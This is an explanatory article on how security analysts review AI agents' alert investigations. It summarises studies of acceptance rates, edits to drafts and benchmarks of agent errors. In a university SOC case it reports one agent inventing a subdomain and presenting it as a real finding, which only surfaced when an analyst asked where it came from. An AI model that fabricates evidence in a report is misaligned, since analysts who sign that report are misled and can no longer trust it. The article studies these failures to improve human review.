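# How security analysts accept or reject suggestions from AI agents during investigations

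## What does an AI agent suggest during a security investigation?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and investigates signs of attack. Detection systems raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. An analyst investigates the alert, decides whether it is harmless, and closes its case record (the ticket) with a written report.

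Researchers and security companies have recently begun to use AI agents for part of this work. An AI agent here is a language model that investigates an alert by choosing and running a series of tool calls, such as log queries. When the analyst opens the ticket, the agent may already have collected evidence, proposed an explanation, reached a verdict, recommended a response and drafted the report, but the analyst still decides what to keep.

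### Why most alerts turn out to be harmless

Security operations centers (SOCs) usually divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts do triage, in which they first investigate an alert and then either close it or escalate it. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for hidden threats (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*).

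Tier 1 analysts see very few successful attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person SOC faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, some of which an automatic blocking system handled alone. About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning the detection rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the organisation keeps that version on purpose to run an old system. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. However, the practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied in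 *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their unwanted alerts to benign triggers.

Those practitioners, like many in the field, call such alerts "false positives". In the stricter sense, a false positive occurs when an analyst or an agent mistakenly judges harmless activity to be malicious, and a false negative occurs when they judge a real attack to be benign. An analyst who correctly closes a benign trigger has made neither mistake.

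Even better detectors would still raise many false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events will raise about 1,010 alerts, 99% of them false. Ndichu and colleagues credit this base-rate argument to Axelsson and regard the rarity of attacks as still a main cause of alert fatigue.

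### Investigating an alert by hand

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert that shows what the work involves. In the project, referred to here as the university SOC study, two of the researchers spent about fourteen months as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC, where they also built an agent for their colleagues.

The alert, from July 2026, was about a machine inside the university that had connected to a Cloudflare tunnel, which lets people reach a computer on a private network from outside. Developers use these tunnels for legitimate work, but the alert also included a warning that a hacking group, BlueAlpha, uses them to control infected machines. The alert did not contain enough information to tell whether this connection was legitimate or malicious.

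An analyst working by hand first looks up the outside address in reputation services, which collect reports of malicious addresses and files. The analyst then queries the central log system to find which internal machine made the connection, but the query returns only an internal network address. Networks assign these addresses to devices temporarily, so the analyst has to check the lease records to learn which device held the address at the time of the connection. A device register then gives the owner's name. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, and the systems are not connected, so the analyst copies values from one browser tab to the next. Banstola and colleagues found that judgement took a small fraction of the time. At the end, the analyst writes the report and attaches screenshots of the results.

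Much of this know-how is unwritten. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior staff at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to document it as 13 steps in four stages. The analyst asks whether the alert is relevant, whether it has fired before or alongside others, what the affected machine normally does, and whether there is evidence that an attack took place and succeeded. The team estimated that this process takes ten minutes per alert.

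The researchers then tested the procedure on ten junior analysts. On alerts that a senior analyst had marked as worth escalating, the five who followed the procedure judged 39 of 44 correctly, compared with 29 of 44 for the five who did not. The groups were small and not randomly assigned. The second group's result still shows that analysts without any AI also dismiss alerts they should escalate, in this case about a third of them.

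### The same alert in an agent's hands

The agent in the university SOC study ran on the university's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model from the company Z.ai. It followed a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning about what it still needs to know and calling a tool to find out. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *LEGION*, describe the cycle as thought, action, observation. (They work for Legion Security, a vendor.)

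For the tunnel alert, the agent might first retrieve the ticket and pick out the two addresses. It then queries a reputation service about the outside address and finds no reports against it. That does not explain who opened the tunnel, so the agent queries the logs and takes the internal address from the result. It searches the lease records and then the device register, and finds that the device is a student's laptop. Its tools cannot provide any more information, so it writes up the case.

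The order of the queries matters. Amouyal and colleagues describe an investigation as a cycle of forming hypotheses from sparse evidence, designing queries to test them, and revising the hypotheses as results come in. An early mistake therefore does lasting damage, because it determines where the agent looks next.

Some designs give the model fewer choices. The workflow in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) starts from a fixed overview of the logs. The model picks from four prepared queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third call reads only that summary, so any clue the summary leaves out cannot influence the verdict. This call returns one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or a request for further investigation, which restarts the cycle.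 The cycle runs at most twice.

Whatever the design, the result reaches the analyst as some version of five suggestions. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Suggestion | What it is | On the tunnel alert |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The records that the agent retrieved | No reports against the outside address; the internal device is a student's laptop |
| Hypothesis | An explanation that would account for the evidence | The student is using a tunnel to reach a personal project from home |
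| Verdict | Benign, uncertain or malicious | Uncertain |
| Recommended action | What the SOC should do next | Contact the student; block the tunnel if there is no reply |
| Report text | A draft that the analyst can file | A summary of the case, with screenshots |

A hypothesis and a verdict are not always separate suggestions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system built by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues in which one component must commit to a "thesis", a proposed decision with its supporting evidence, before another component challenges it.

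An analyst can accept one of the five and reject another. For example, an analyst who has worked at the university for a year knows that students often set up tunnels, a fact the agent could not have found with any of its tools. That analyst might keep the evidence, change the verdict from uncertain to benign and delete the recommended action. Decisions like this were common in the university SOC study, where the draft's content reached the final report on 91% of tickets, but the verdict did on only 67% and the recommended action on 69%.

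An agent can also get one suggestion right and another wrong. For example, it might correctly call the tunnel harmless after identifying the wrong laptop. If the analyst signs that draft, the SOC will have made the right decision, but its record will name the wrong laptop.

### When acceptance is a mistake

For any single suggestion there are four possible outcomes.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
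|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's suggestion when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that both are common measures, though researchers disagree about the details. These measures fit security work imperfectly, because a verdict of "uncertain" can't be right or wrong in the way that "benign" can, and an analyst who rejects a wrong explanation may replace it with another wrong one.

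Causes of over-reliance include haste, inexperience and automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises older research that links automation bias to two sorts of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an analyst closes the case on a real attack because the agent judged it benign. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an analyst never looks for a second infected computer because the agent's draft mentions only one. Counting accepted and rejected suggestions will not reveal this omission, because the agent made no suggestion about the second computer.

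How often analysts accept an agent's suggestions is a poor measure of success, as an invented example shows. An agent judges 100 alerts to be benign or malicious, and 90 of its verdicts are right. Three analysts review all of the verdicts, and whenever one of them rejects a verdict, the opposite verdict goes into the ticket.

| Analyst | Right verdicts accepted (of 90) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Correct tickets |
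|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80 |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90 |

Ana and Ben accept the agent's verdicts at the same rate. Ana rejects exactly the ten verdicts that are wrong, while Ben rejects ten correct ones and accepts all of the agent's errors. Carla approves every verdict without reading it and still closes more tickets correctly than Ben.

If each alert has only two possible verdicts, the agent is right on a share *a* of the alerts, and the analyst accepts a share *r* of its verdicts, then the share of correct tickets can be anywhere from |*a* + *r* − 1| to 1 − |*a* − *r*|. For Ana and Ben, the range is 80% to 100%. It can be much wider when the agent's accuracy and the acceptance rate are both lower. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right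 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, so final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

Separate rates for over-reliance and under-reliance show how Ben and Ana differ. Ben accepts all ten wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 100%, and rejects ten of the 90 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 11%. Both of Ana's rates are 0%. Calculating either rate requires knowing which verdicts were right, and a working SOC often never finds out.

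Even when a person agrees with a correct verdict, they may not have relied on it. If their own first judgement already matched the advice, nobody can tell, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance. To avoid this problem, 20 of the 22 laboratory experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice (20 of the 22 also tested novices rather than professionals). An analyst who starts from the agent's draft records no first judgement, so the filed ticket does not show what they would have concluded alone.

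### What the errors cost, and who answers for them

Ben and Carla each accept ten wrong verdicts, but the damage depends heavily on whether those verdicts are false negatives or false positives. A false negative usually does more harm because, as Tsegai and colleagues explain, a closed alert may get no further review, which leaves the attacker free to continue, while a needless escalation takes up a colleague's attention. Each of the five standard agent designs they tested missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts.

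Suppose, for illustration, that a needless escalation costs £50 in staff time and a missed intrusion costs £500,000. An analyst who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because a 1% chance of losing £500,000 is an expected loss of £5,000. Closing the alert is cheaper only when the chance of a real attack is below one in 10,000. But no SOC could afford to escalate everything. Escalating 24,000 alerts a day, the bottom of the range at the supercomputing centre, would cost £1.2 million daily.

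The imbalance has exceptions. One intrusion can set off many alerts, so an analyst who wrongly closes one may get another chance to catch it. In a case reconstructed by Yang and colleagues, one compromised server triggered more than a thousand alerts. A false positive can also do more harm than a missed attack if it leads the SOC to disconnect a system that the whole organisation depends on.

A breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, shows what an attacker can do with extra time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes it in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). In March 2023 an employee's device downloaded a malicious file, and a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond within an hour but took 58 hours to quarantine the device. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy,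 the attacker gained a domain administrator account, which controls much of the network, within four hours of the download. The attacker went on to steal the personal information of 6.6 million people. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita 14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* notes that Capita reportedly had one SOC analyst per shift at the time. The understaffed team responded slowly, but nobody had judged the alert benign, and the regulator's statement mentions no AI agent. A wrongly closed alert would give an attacker the same freedom, possibly for longer.

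For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Participants described their worry shifting from the false positives that fill their days to the false negatives that over-reliance on these models could produce.

The analyst who signs the ticket is responsible for such a mistake. The agent in the university SOC study could read records but could not close a ticket, disable an account or change anything else. The analyst made the decision, filed the report under their own name and had to answer for it, even if the agent had supplied false information. This responsibility within the SOC is different from legal liability. The ICO fined two Capita companies, for example, not the person on shift. Analysts still have a good reason to check a draft before they sign it, but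 Banstola and colleagues point out that an analyst gains nothing from the agent if verifying its work takes longer than investigating by hand.

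## Which parts of an agent's investigation do analysts keep?

Before analysts had agents, they used chat assistants and had to ask for each thing they wanted. Records of those chats are a useful starting point because they show what analysts chose to ask for. An agent provides evidence, a verdict and a report together, whether or not the analyst wants all three.

### What analysts asked a chat assistant for

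Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks for attacks, in SOCs in Ireland and Canada (CSIRO, 2025). More than half did first-line triage, and all but three had at least three years' experience. They had volunteered for the trial and could use the model for any work task. CSIRO, the Australian science agency, ran the research, and eSentire helped to fund it.

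The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned commands, the instructions that a person or program gives to a computer. Analysts often come across unfamiliar commands in logs, and many asked GPT-4 "what does [x] do". Another 22% of the queries asked for help with writing. An analyst would paste in an incident description and type "make this better", and sometimes then ask GPT-4 to shorten it. A further 11% concerned code and scripts.

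Analysts asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4% of the queries. The share was 3% among the roughly 950 queries about commands, where that question would seem most natural, and only seven analysts asked it.

Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence and context to a ready-made judgement. That may be true, but the conditions of the trial could also explain the result. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so they could rarely have given it a whole case to judge. They may also have received opinions without asking for them, since GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended a next step when an analyst asked only what a command did.

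The researchers did not systematically analyse GPT-4's answers and had no data on what the analysts did with them, so their figures show what analysts requested, not what they kept. Usage was very uneven, with one of the 45 analysts sending about 600 of the queries and 34 being light users. The two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the ten most active analysts.

### The university SOC study

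Researchers can study what analysts keep by comparing an agent's draft with the report the analyst files. Banstola and colleagues did this in the university SOC study. During the last four months of their fourteen months of fieldwork, they let other analysts use the agent they had built. They examined the 108 tickets those analysts ran through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026, excluding their own tickets.

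Most of the SOC's analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers gave access only to analysts the managers considered more experienced, to reduce the risk that someone would miss an error in the agent's output. All had worked there for at least six months. The results may not apply to beginners, who have less knowledge to check a draft against.

Six analysts used the agent, but three of them supplied 100 of the 108 tickets (42, 39 and 19), so the percentages below mostly describe those three people's habits.

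Analysts chose whether to use the agent and for which tickets. Even in the last four weeks that the researchers tracked, it handled just under half of the SOC's tickets. Analysts may have chosen tickets they expected the agent to handle well, which would raise every acceptance rate in the study. On about half of the 108 tickets, the agent was also following instructions written by an analyst, so its drafts already reflected that analyst's preferences.

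The agent mainly used GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters), and analysts could switch to Qwen3.6 (35 billion) or gpt-oss (20 billion). The study has no data on how analysts would treat drafts from the much larger commercial models. The researchers also changed the agent during the four months, so the 108 drafts did not all come from the same version.

For each ticket, two researchers compared the draft with the filed report and marked which of 30 codes applied, such as "text used verbatim" or "analyst added text". They settled the definitions on the first 30 tickets and coded the other 78 separately, agreeing on 99% of decisions. This agreement shows that the codes were clear enough to apply consistently, but it doesn't rule out bias, since the coders belonged to the team that had built the agent. Funding came from two American public bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Office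 of Naval Research, rather than from a vendor.

### How much of the text survived

The researchers measured draft reuse, the textual similarity between the agent's draft and the filed report, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The measure, from a software library called RapidFuzz, compares the words in the two texts and ignores their order. According to the library's documentation, the score falls only when each text contains words that the other lacks, so if an analyst only deletes the last paragraph of a draft, the score is still 100%.

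A reversed verdict also has little effect on the score. If the draft reads "the laptop opened a tunnel and the traffic is malicious" and the analyst changes the last word to "benign", the library's method rates the two sentences as 92% similar. In a full report, changing that one word would lower the score even less.

The ten reports that analysts wrote from scratch still had a median score of 51.3%, because a report and a draft about the same incident contain the same addresses, device names and alert signature. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the analyst kept half of the draft. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because a few of these ten reports scored around 75% or higher.

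Across all 108 tickets, the median score was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. The mean is lower because the scores fall into two groups. Of the reports, 59 scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and only 21 fell in between. The codes also show both extremes, with analysts using the text verbatim on 35 tickets and not at all on 10. They used part of it on the other 63.

Banstola and colleagues say that analysts usually accept an agent's draft whole, and that when they reject one, they write their own report instead of reusing the sound parts. The first claim fits the figures well, but the second is too strong, because the coders found some of the agent's prose in 21 of the 28 reports that scored below 75%.

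The 63 partly used drafts show what analysts changed.

| Main edit | Tickets | Median draft reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the recommended action | 20 | 97.9% |
| Trimmed the text | 8 | 96.2% |
| Softened the verdict | 8 | 93.8% |
| Condensed the report | 7 | 64.6% |
| Rewrote much of it | 7 | 59.7% |
| Reframed the case | 6 | 67.1% |
| Extended it, or tidied it up | 7 | Too few of each to average |

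In the most common edit, the analyst pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the advice about what to do next. Analysts also kept most of the wording in the eight cases where they softened the verdict. Reuse scores are high in both cases, even though the analysts disagreed with the agent's advice or verdict, which matters more than the wording.

### Content, verdict and recommendation

For each ticket, the researchers therefore checked separately whether any of the draft's text reached the filed report, whether the analyst filed the same verdict, and whether the analyst kept the recommended action. They counted verdicts only as benign, uncertain or malicious.

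| Layer | Tickets on which the analyst kept it | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The gap between the first figure and the other two is the study's best-known result, but it depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted a ticket as "content kept" if some of the agent's prose remained, but they required the verdict to match exactly. If they had also required the text to remain verbatim, the first figure would be 35 of 108 (32%), and content would be the layer analysts kept least often.

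The 34 tickets on which analysts deleted the recommendation provide better evidence. Median draft reuse on these tickets was 94.2%, compared with 97.2% on tickets where analysts kept the recommendation. Deleting a paragraph hardly affects the score, so the similar figures are not evidence about the recommendation itself. They do show that analysts who rejected the agent's advice still used its investigation, since they mostly left the rest of the draft unchanged.

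"Content" is also a broad category, covering the evidence, the explanation and the wording. A ticket would still count as "content kept" if the analyst kept the log records but replaced the explanation. The other codes give some idea of how complete the evidence was. Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 95 tickets, but added their own images on 51. They added substantial text on 26 tickets, and on 12 they supplied details that the agent's tools had failed to find, such as the name of the device or its user.

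The 69% figure for recommendations overstates how often analysts accepted the agent's advice. It includes 38 tickets on which the agent had judged the alert benign and proposed no action, so the analyst had nothing to strike out. On the other 70 tickets, where the agent thought something might be wrong, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and struck it out 34 times.

Striking out a recommendation did not always mean the analyst disagreed with it. On two of the tickets, somebody had already done what the agent recommended, disabling the user's account in one case and blocking the traffic in the other.

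Recommendations and verdicts are not fully independent either. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) includes the instructions for an earlier version of the agent. These told the model to recommend blocking the outside address whenever it concluded that the traffic was malicious, and to make at most two recommendations. If later versions kept the blocking rule, an analyst who rejected a malicious verdict would naturally delete the advice that came with it, so one disagreement would lower both rates.

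### Nearly every change was towards benign

The next table compares the agent's verdicts with those analysts filed. A few cells are calculated by subtraction from the study's totals. The last column shows how often analysts struck out the recommended action.

| Agent's verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious | Recommendation struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
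| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts changed 36 of the agent's verdicts, making 34 milder and changing two from uncertain to malicious. They did not change any benign verdicts, and the researchers found no ticket on which an analyst had added an action or made one more severe. The agent had called 38 of the alerts benign, and the analysts closed 71 as benign.

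Most of the verdicts that analysts changed were ones the agent had marked uncertain. The agent often gave no firm verdict, but the analysts usually did, mostly because they knew what was normal on their network. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that became benign, 15 came from one kind of alert, the Cloudflare tunnel warning. The pattern might be much weaker in a SOC that rarely sees that alert.

Analysts usually kept most of the agent's draft when they changed an uncertain verdict to benign. Median draft reuse was 97.4% when the two verdicts matched and 96.4% when only one of them was uncertain. It fell to 67.9% on the seven tickets where the agent concluded "malicious" and the analyst filed "benign". Seven tickets is a very small sample, but the drop makes sense, because an analyst who thinks that nothing happened has to change the draft's argument for an attack as well as its conclusion.

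On 26 tickets the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. This can be good practice, because an analyst who recognises a student's tunnel has resolved the doubt, and a report that still expressed it would be misleading. But the filed text may no longer show that there was a doubt or what resolved it. Analysts often look at how colleagues closed earlier alerts of the same type, and without that record they cannot tell whether a benign verdict rested on evidence in the logs or on one person's knowledge of the campus.

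The table may also miss some disagreements. Analysts could question the agent or ask it to look again before they filed anything, and they sent it at least one such message on 17 tickets. In an example from the paper on the earlier version, an alert warned of an attempt to attack a database through a web server. The agent agreed that the traffic was malicious and recommended isolating the server. One of the researchers, working as an analyst, asked it to check the traffic itself. The traffic turned out to be a request for an image file whose name contained the word "Reverse", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. If the researchers compared a revised draft like this one with the filed report, they would count an agreement, although the analyst had rejected the agent's first answer.

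### Why acceptance does not measure accuracy

These figures do not measure how often the agent was right. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with what analysts filed, and had no independent record of what happened on the network. The analysts had also read the agent's reasoning before they decided, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against reading their comparison of verdicts as a table of right and wrong answers.

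The acceptance rates don't show whether the analysts' 36 changes were correct. If they all were, the analysts improved a third of the agent's verdicts, and the study would be a strong argument for human review. If they were all mistakes, the analysts dismissed a series of justified warnings. The truth is probably much closer to the first case, given how ordinary many of these alerts were.

The 72 matching verdicts are just as ambiguous, because over-reliance would also appear in the data as agreement.

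The researchers reviewed the seven tickets on which the analyst had reversed a malicious verdict. They judged that the agent was clearly wrong on one and that the other six could have been decided either way. This review was useful, but it could only reveal errors that an analyst had already objected to. To find errors that analysts missed, the researchers would have to check the tickets on which everyone agreed.

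Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which matter most here because any mistake among them would be a false negative. The agent may well have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless, but a benign verdict may also have given analysts little reason to look further. Even if someone had rechecked all 38 and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 8%, and that figure assumes a random sample, which these tickets were not.

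Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. These analysts would have to work without seeing the agent's draft, which could influence them too. They would also need to know the university well. A newcomer might call a student's tunnel uncertain for the same reason the agent did, so agreement between the two would not show that the agent was right.

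## What mistakes do investigation agents make, and which can a reviewer see?

Researchers can count an agent's mistakes only if they know the right answers, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which use recorded or simulated attacks. But most benchmarks involve no human reviewer, and some mistakes are much easier to spot in a draft than others.

| Mistake | What the analyst sees | What would expose it |
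|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | An error message | Nothing more is needed |
| Invented detail | A detail that looks like any other | Tracing it back to a record |
| Evidence never retrieved | Usually nothing | Knowing what else the agent could have searched for |
| Correct fact, wrong interpretation | A true fact and a plausible conclusion | Knowledge of the network or of the attack |
| Text planted by an attacker | A genuine record with misleading content | Asking who could have written it |

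### Failed calls and invented details

On two tickets in the university SOC study, the agent made an invalid tool call that returned an error. On one ticket, it gave an IP address to a reputation service that accepts only domain names, and on the other, it called a signature-lookup tool by a name that did not exist. The agent's interface displayed every call and response, so an analyst could see both errors.

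A third failure produced no error message. An alert had fired because a domain name matched a pattern typical of tunnels, and the agent's draft listed a subdomain as a suspicious indicator. The model had made up the subdomain, which fitted the pattern but appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. According to Banstola and colleagues, nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst found this out only by asking where the subdomain had come from. If the analyst hadn't asked, the SOC might have filed a report about an address that no machine had contacted.

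The researchers recorded only this one invented detail in 108 tickets. There could be more, because a detail that fools an analyst may also fool a researcher who reads the ticket later.

The SIABENCH benchmark provides a larger sample of visible and silent failures. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations adapted from security training sites, with 229 questions in total. The team came from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, and Canadian public bodies funded the work.

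An agent could fail a question by giving up, running out of turns or answering wrongly. A reviewer can see the first two failures because they leave the question unanswered, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

| Model | Gave up or ran out of turns | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 11.5% |

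The newer model from each company failed less often. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, visible failures fell by more than 80% but wrong answers fell by only about a fifth, so roughly three-quarters of GPT-5's failures were silent. The two Claude models do not show this shift. All four models are now at least a year old, and current models may do better.

Many wrong answers were caused by earlier ones. If an agent failed to extract a malicious PDF from the recorded traffic, for example, it could not answer later questions about that PDF. This helps explain why Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 82% of the questions right in an average investigation but got all of them right in only 8 of the 25.

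### When the agent never finds the evidence

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to test whether agents can find the evidence they need. They took four days of logs recorded on a test network during a staged attack and replayed them through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system. They selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. An agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for any other information it needed. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert and could not answer "uncertain".

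The four-person team, which includes one Google employee, compared five common agent designs. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the same search tools.

| Design | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next call | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
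| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other numbers in the paper. The simplest design missed the fewest attacks, while the most complex one missed the most and processed over six times as much text. The university SOC's agent also used the ReAct design, but with different models, tools and instructions.

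Many of the missed attacks followed empty searches. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, although it showed only that one search had found nothing.

In a later test with a different design, an attacker had tried a long list of page addresses on a web server. The agent searched for one of those addresses, which appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert and closed the case. Searching for the attacker's IP address would probably have revealed the other attempts.

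Agents' habit of dismissing alerts after an empty search is hard to notice because the dismissals are usually correct. Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 82% of those dismissals were correct. The habit would look even more reliable in a SOC where attacks are rarer.

Empty searches only partly explain the missed attacks. In 391 of the 602 investigations that missed an attack, the agent had found at least one record and still dismissed the alert. Some attacks also leave few traces, which makes them harder to search for and to judge. Still, the logs usually contained enough evidence, because for 199 of the 225 attack alerts, at least one of the five designs caught the attack.

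Reviewers can see that evidence is missing when they know a report should contain it. For example, analysts could see when the university's agent had failed to identify a device or its user. But if an agent never looks for a second infected computer, nothing in its report shows that it skipped this search.

### Why a second look can make things worse

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both ask the model to review its own work, and in both cases the review did more harm than good.

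| Design | Verdicts changed in review | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 | 25 | 132 |

The reviews changed the verdicts in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false positives rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification more often turned escalations into dismissals, which cut the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

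In both designs, the model reviews its verdict in the same context as the investigation, so it rereads its earlier reasoning along with the evidence. It rarely looked for new evidence. Self-Refine reversed 74 of its 95 verdicts without retrieving another record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it already had. An analyst should therefore give little weight to a note in the draft that the agent has double-checked its verdict, unless the check involved new evidence.

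### Thesis, challenge and judgement

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which separate components investigate an alert and review the result. The first component, the Strategist, decides what to search for. Ordinary software runs the searches and records the results, distinguishing searches that found nothing from searches that failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict, called a thesis, and cite its evidence.

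A second component, the Adversary, challenges the thesis. It can read the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it does not follow the same line of thought. It may object that a record contradicts the thesis or that something important is missing.

A third component, the Judge, weighs the thesis against the challenge. It escalates an alert only if there are concrete signs of an attack, and dismisses one only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the case. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

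In one example, the Strategist found seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that all seven came from one internal address, that there had been no failed attempts, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA, also using GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best of the five earlier designs missed 40.4%. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which 12 were false positives. Each investigation cost about 11 cents, roughly the same as with Chain-of-Verification.

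The challenge and judgement steps reduced false positives but did not cause the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. Without these steps, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts but raised 43 false positives instead of 12.

The Strategist's instructions are a more likely cause. They tell the model to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try different searches when one returns nothing, and to escalate an alert that shows clear signs of an attacker's tools even if no other record supports it. None of the five earlier designs required a fuller investigation before dismissal. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text.

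The benchmark may also have been easier than it looks. Two types of web-server error alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that escalated only those two types would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than AIDA did, and raised no false positives. On a live network, broken links and faulty software can cause similar errors. The researchers did not tell the agents about this pattern, but did adjust AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

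AIDA also did well on a second staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts. But both recordings come from the same collection, so neither shows how AIDA would perform on an unrelated network.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, performed as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. The larger gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, missed 39% of the attacks under the same instructions. A SOC that runs its own models, as the university does, could not assume that a larger one would be safer.

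### Correct facts, wrong conclusions

An agent can retrieve the right records and still misread them. In the university SOC study, one alert flagged a Windows computer for contacting a harmless service that tells visitors their public IP address. Some malware uses such services, so the alert included a link to a report on one malware sample as background. The agent named the malware in its draft and wrote as though the sample had been found on the computer. The sample and the link were real, but nothing connected them to the computer. The agent also wrote that it had found no matching activity there, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction.

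This was the one clear error among the seven tickets on which analysts changed a malicious verdict to benign. Five of the other six depended on how to weigh a malicious signature against an IP address with a clean reputation. On four of those five, the agent called the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The analysts agreed with the agent on the facts but interpreted them differently, and they could see all the information they needed to disagree.

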